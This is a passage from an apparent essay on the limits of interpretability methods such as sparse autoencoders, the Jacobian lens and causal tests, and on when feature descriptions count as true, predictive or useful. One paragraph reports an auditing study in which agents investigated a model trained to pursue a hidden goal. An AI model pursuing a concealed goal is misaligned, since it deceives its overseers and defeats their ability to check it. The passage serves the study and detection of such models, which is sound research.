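Suppose a hidden state has one number for "plural" and one for "French", so that a French plural noun is (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the noun as plural plus French. A dictionary that also contains (0.71, 0.71) can describe it just as accurately with a single feature for French plurals. That feature has an activity of 1.41, while the other two add up to 2, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained to keep total activity low would use the single feature. Although the hidden states are the same, the first dictionary suggests that French shares a plural feature with other languages, and the second suggests that French has its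 own.

The Jacobian lens has a similar difficulty. The vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so many different combinations of token directions add up to the same state. The researchers look for a combination that uses only a few tokens, and acknowledge that it isn't unique.

SAEs differ from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values between runs. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared between runs.

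This is an argument against a single correct dictionary if every run should find all of the model's real features. But each run may find a different part of a larger set, and the features that keep recurring would then be the best candidates for units the model itself uses. This explanation is reasonable, but features could also recur because of the text.

Even a network with random parameters gives different tokens different hidden states, so a feature can respond to "France" in a network that has learned nothing about France. This helps to explain why, in some of the experiments that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, features from untrained models scored about as well on automatic labels as features from trained ones. Using this result to criticise the method assumes that a method for finding what a model has learned should find much less in an untrained model. The best answer is to run the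 method on both trained and untrained models and count only the difference. The untrained layers in Chi and colleagues' study of grammar make this comparison possible.

### Different explanations of the same behaviour

The same uncertainty affects explanations of how a model computes something. For example, a neuron might output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. It computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", but "or" if 0 stands for "true" in both the inputs and the output, because the output is then true whenever at least one input is.

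In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for explanations of tiny networks trained on logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network.

Their argument assumes that explanations which pass the same tests are equally good. Stricter tests would eliminate some of these explanations. Others are compatible. For example, if two attention heads can each make a verb agree with its subject, an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. However, no test of the neuron's behaviour could decide between "and" and "or", because both interpretations predict the same output for every input.

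*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) argues that causal tests can become meaningless. Such a test maps a model's hidden states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as whether the subject is plural. Researchers change a variable, convert the change back into a hidden state, and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

If researchers may use any conversion, however complicated, and every sentence has its own hidden state, the conversion could be a long list. The list would mark the right sentences as plural and supply, for each answer the algorithm requires, a hidden state that happens to produce it. The match would then come from the conversion rather than from the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted conversions can match any network to any algorithm. In one of their experiments,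 even language models with random parameters passed the test perfectly.

The proof depends on unrestricted conversions, so the obvious remedy is to restrict them. Boguraev and colleagues, for instance, allowed only a single direction for grammatical number. Like a linear probe, a simple conversion finds information that the model's next block can also access easily. But the restriction relies on an assumption about how models represent things, and that assumption can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found that the character count follows a curve through six dimensions, which a single direction would match poorly.

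Researchers can also set the conversion before they see the test. The Jacobian lens takes its directions from general text, so they cannot have been fitted to questions about spiders. This makes successful exchanges with the lens much less open to the objection.

### Successful edits and converging models

There are two main arguments that descriptions can capture something real. The first is that edits based on them work. This is good evidence if a false description would seldom predict the effect of the same edit in many different contexts. Anthropic's researchers exchanged one country for another, such as France for China, in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. The model gave the right answer for the new country in 42 of 48 trials. The same procedure with small numbers failed in all 48 trials, at least at normal strength. The token directions seem to match how the model represents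 countries. They may not match how it represents small numbers, or the model may calculate with these numbers in some other way.

Successful edits are still consistent with more than one description. In the French example, adding (1, 1) to a hidden state makes a noun both French and plural, whether we describe the edit as one feature or two. Only a different edit, such as one that makes an English noun plural, would show whether it is useful to treat the two features as separate.

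The second argument is that separately trained models become similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) report that as networks improve, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when some were trained on text and others on images. Huh and colleagues propose that the networks are approaching the same model of the world. The single-language models that Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared fit this pattern, since they arranged translated sentences in similar ways.

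The argument depends on the assumption that structure found in independent runs is not an accident of any one run. That seems right, but the agreement is about distances between hidden states, which do not determine a dictionary of features. The distances stay the same if all the states are rotated together, or if (1, 1) is described with one feature instead of two. Convergence is therefore good evidence about which sentences models treat as similar, but weak evidence for any particular list of features. Models with similar architectures and training text could also converge on the same error.

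### True, predictive or useful

The objections are strongest against the claim that a description is uniquely true, meaning that no other description fits all the evidence equally well. They are much weaker against a description meant only to predict what a model will do on new text or after a new edit. The descriptions "and" and "or" predict the neuron's behaviour equally well.

How well a description predicts depends on where people test it, so a label that works in English can fail in Serbian. Even when a probe predicts the links in a syntax tree, that doesn't show that the model uses linguists' categories.

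Usefulness is a separate question, because it depends on the task and the alternatives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents could search the pretraining text, which contained documents that revealed the goal, the search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of computation, at about 500 output tokens for each hidden state.

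The Russian conversation meets the three standards to different degrees.

| Standard | Question | Descriptions of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniquely true | Does any other description fit as well? | Yes, the states could concern only the language of the reply |
| Predictive | Did they forecast anything new? | Yes, the model replied in Russian without "vodka" |
| Useful | Did they help with a task? | Yes, they led researchers to faulty training data |

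Finding the faulty examples in the training data showed that the descriptions were worth reading, but not that they were right about the user. The examples were there whether or not the model represented the user as Russian.
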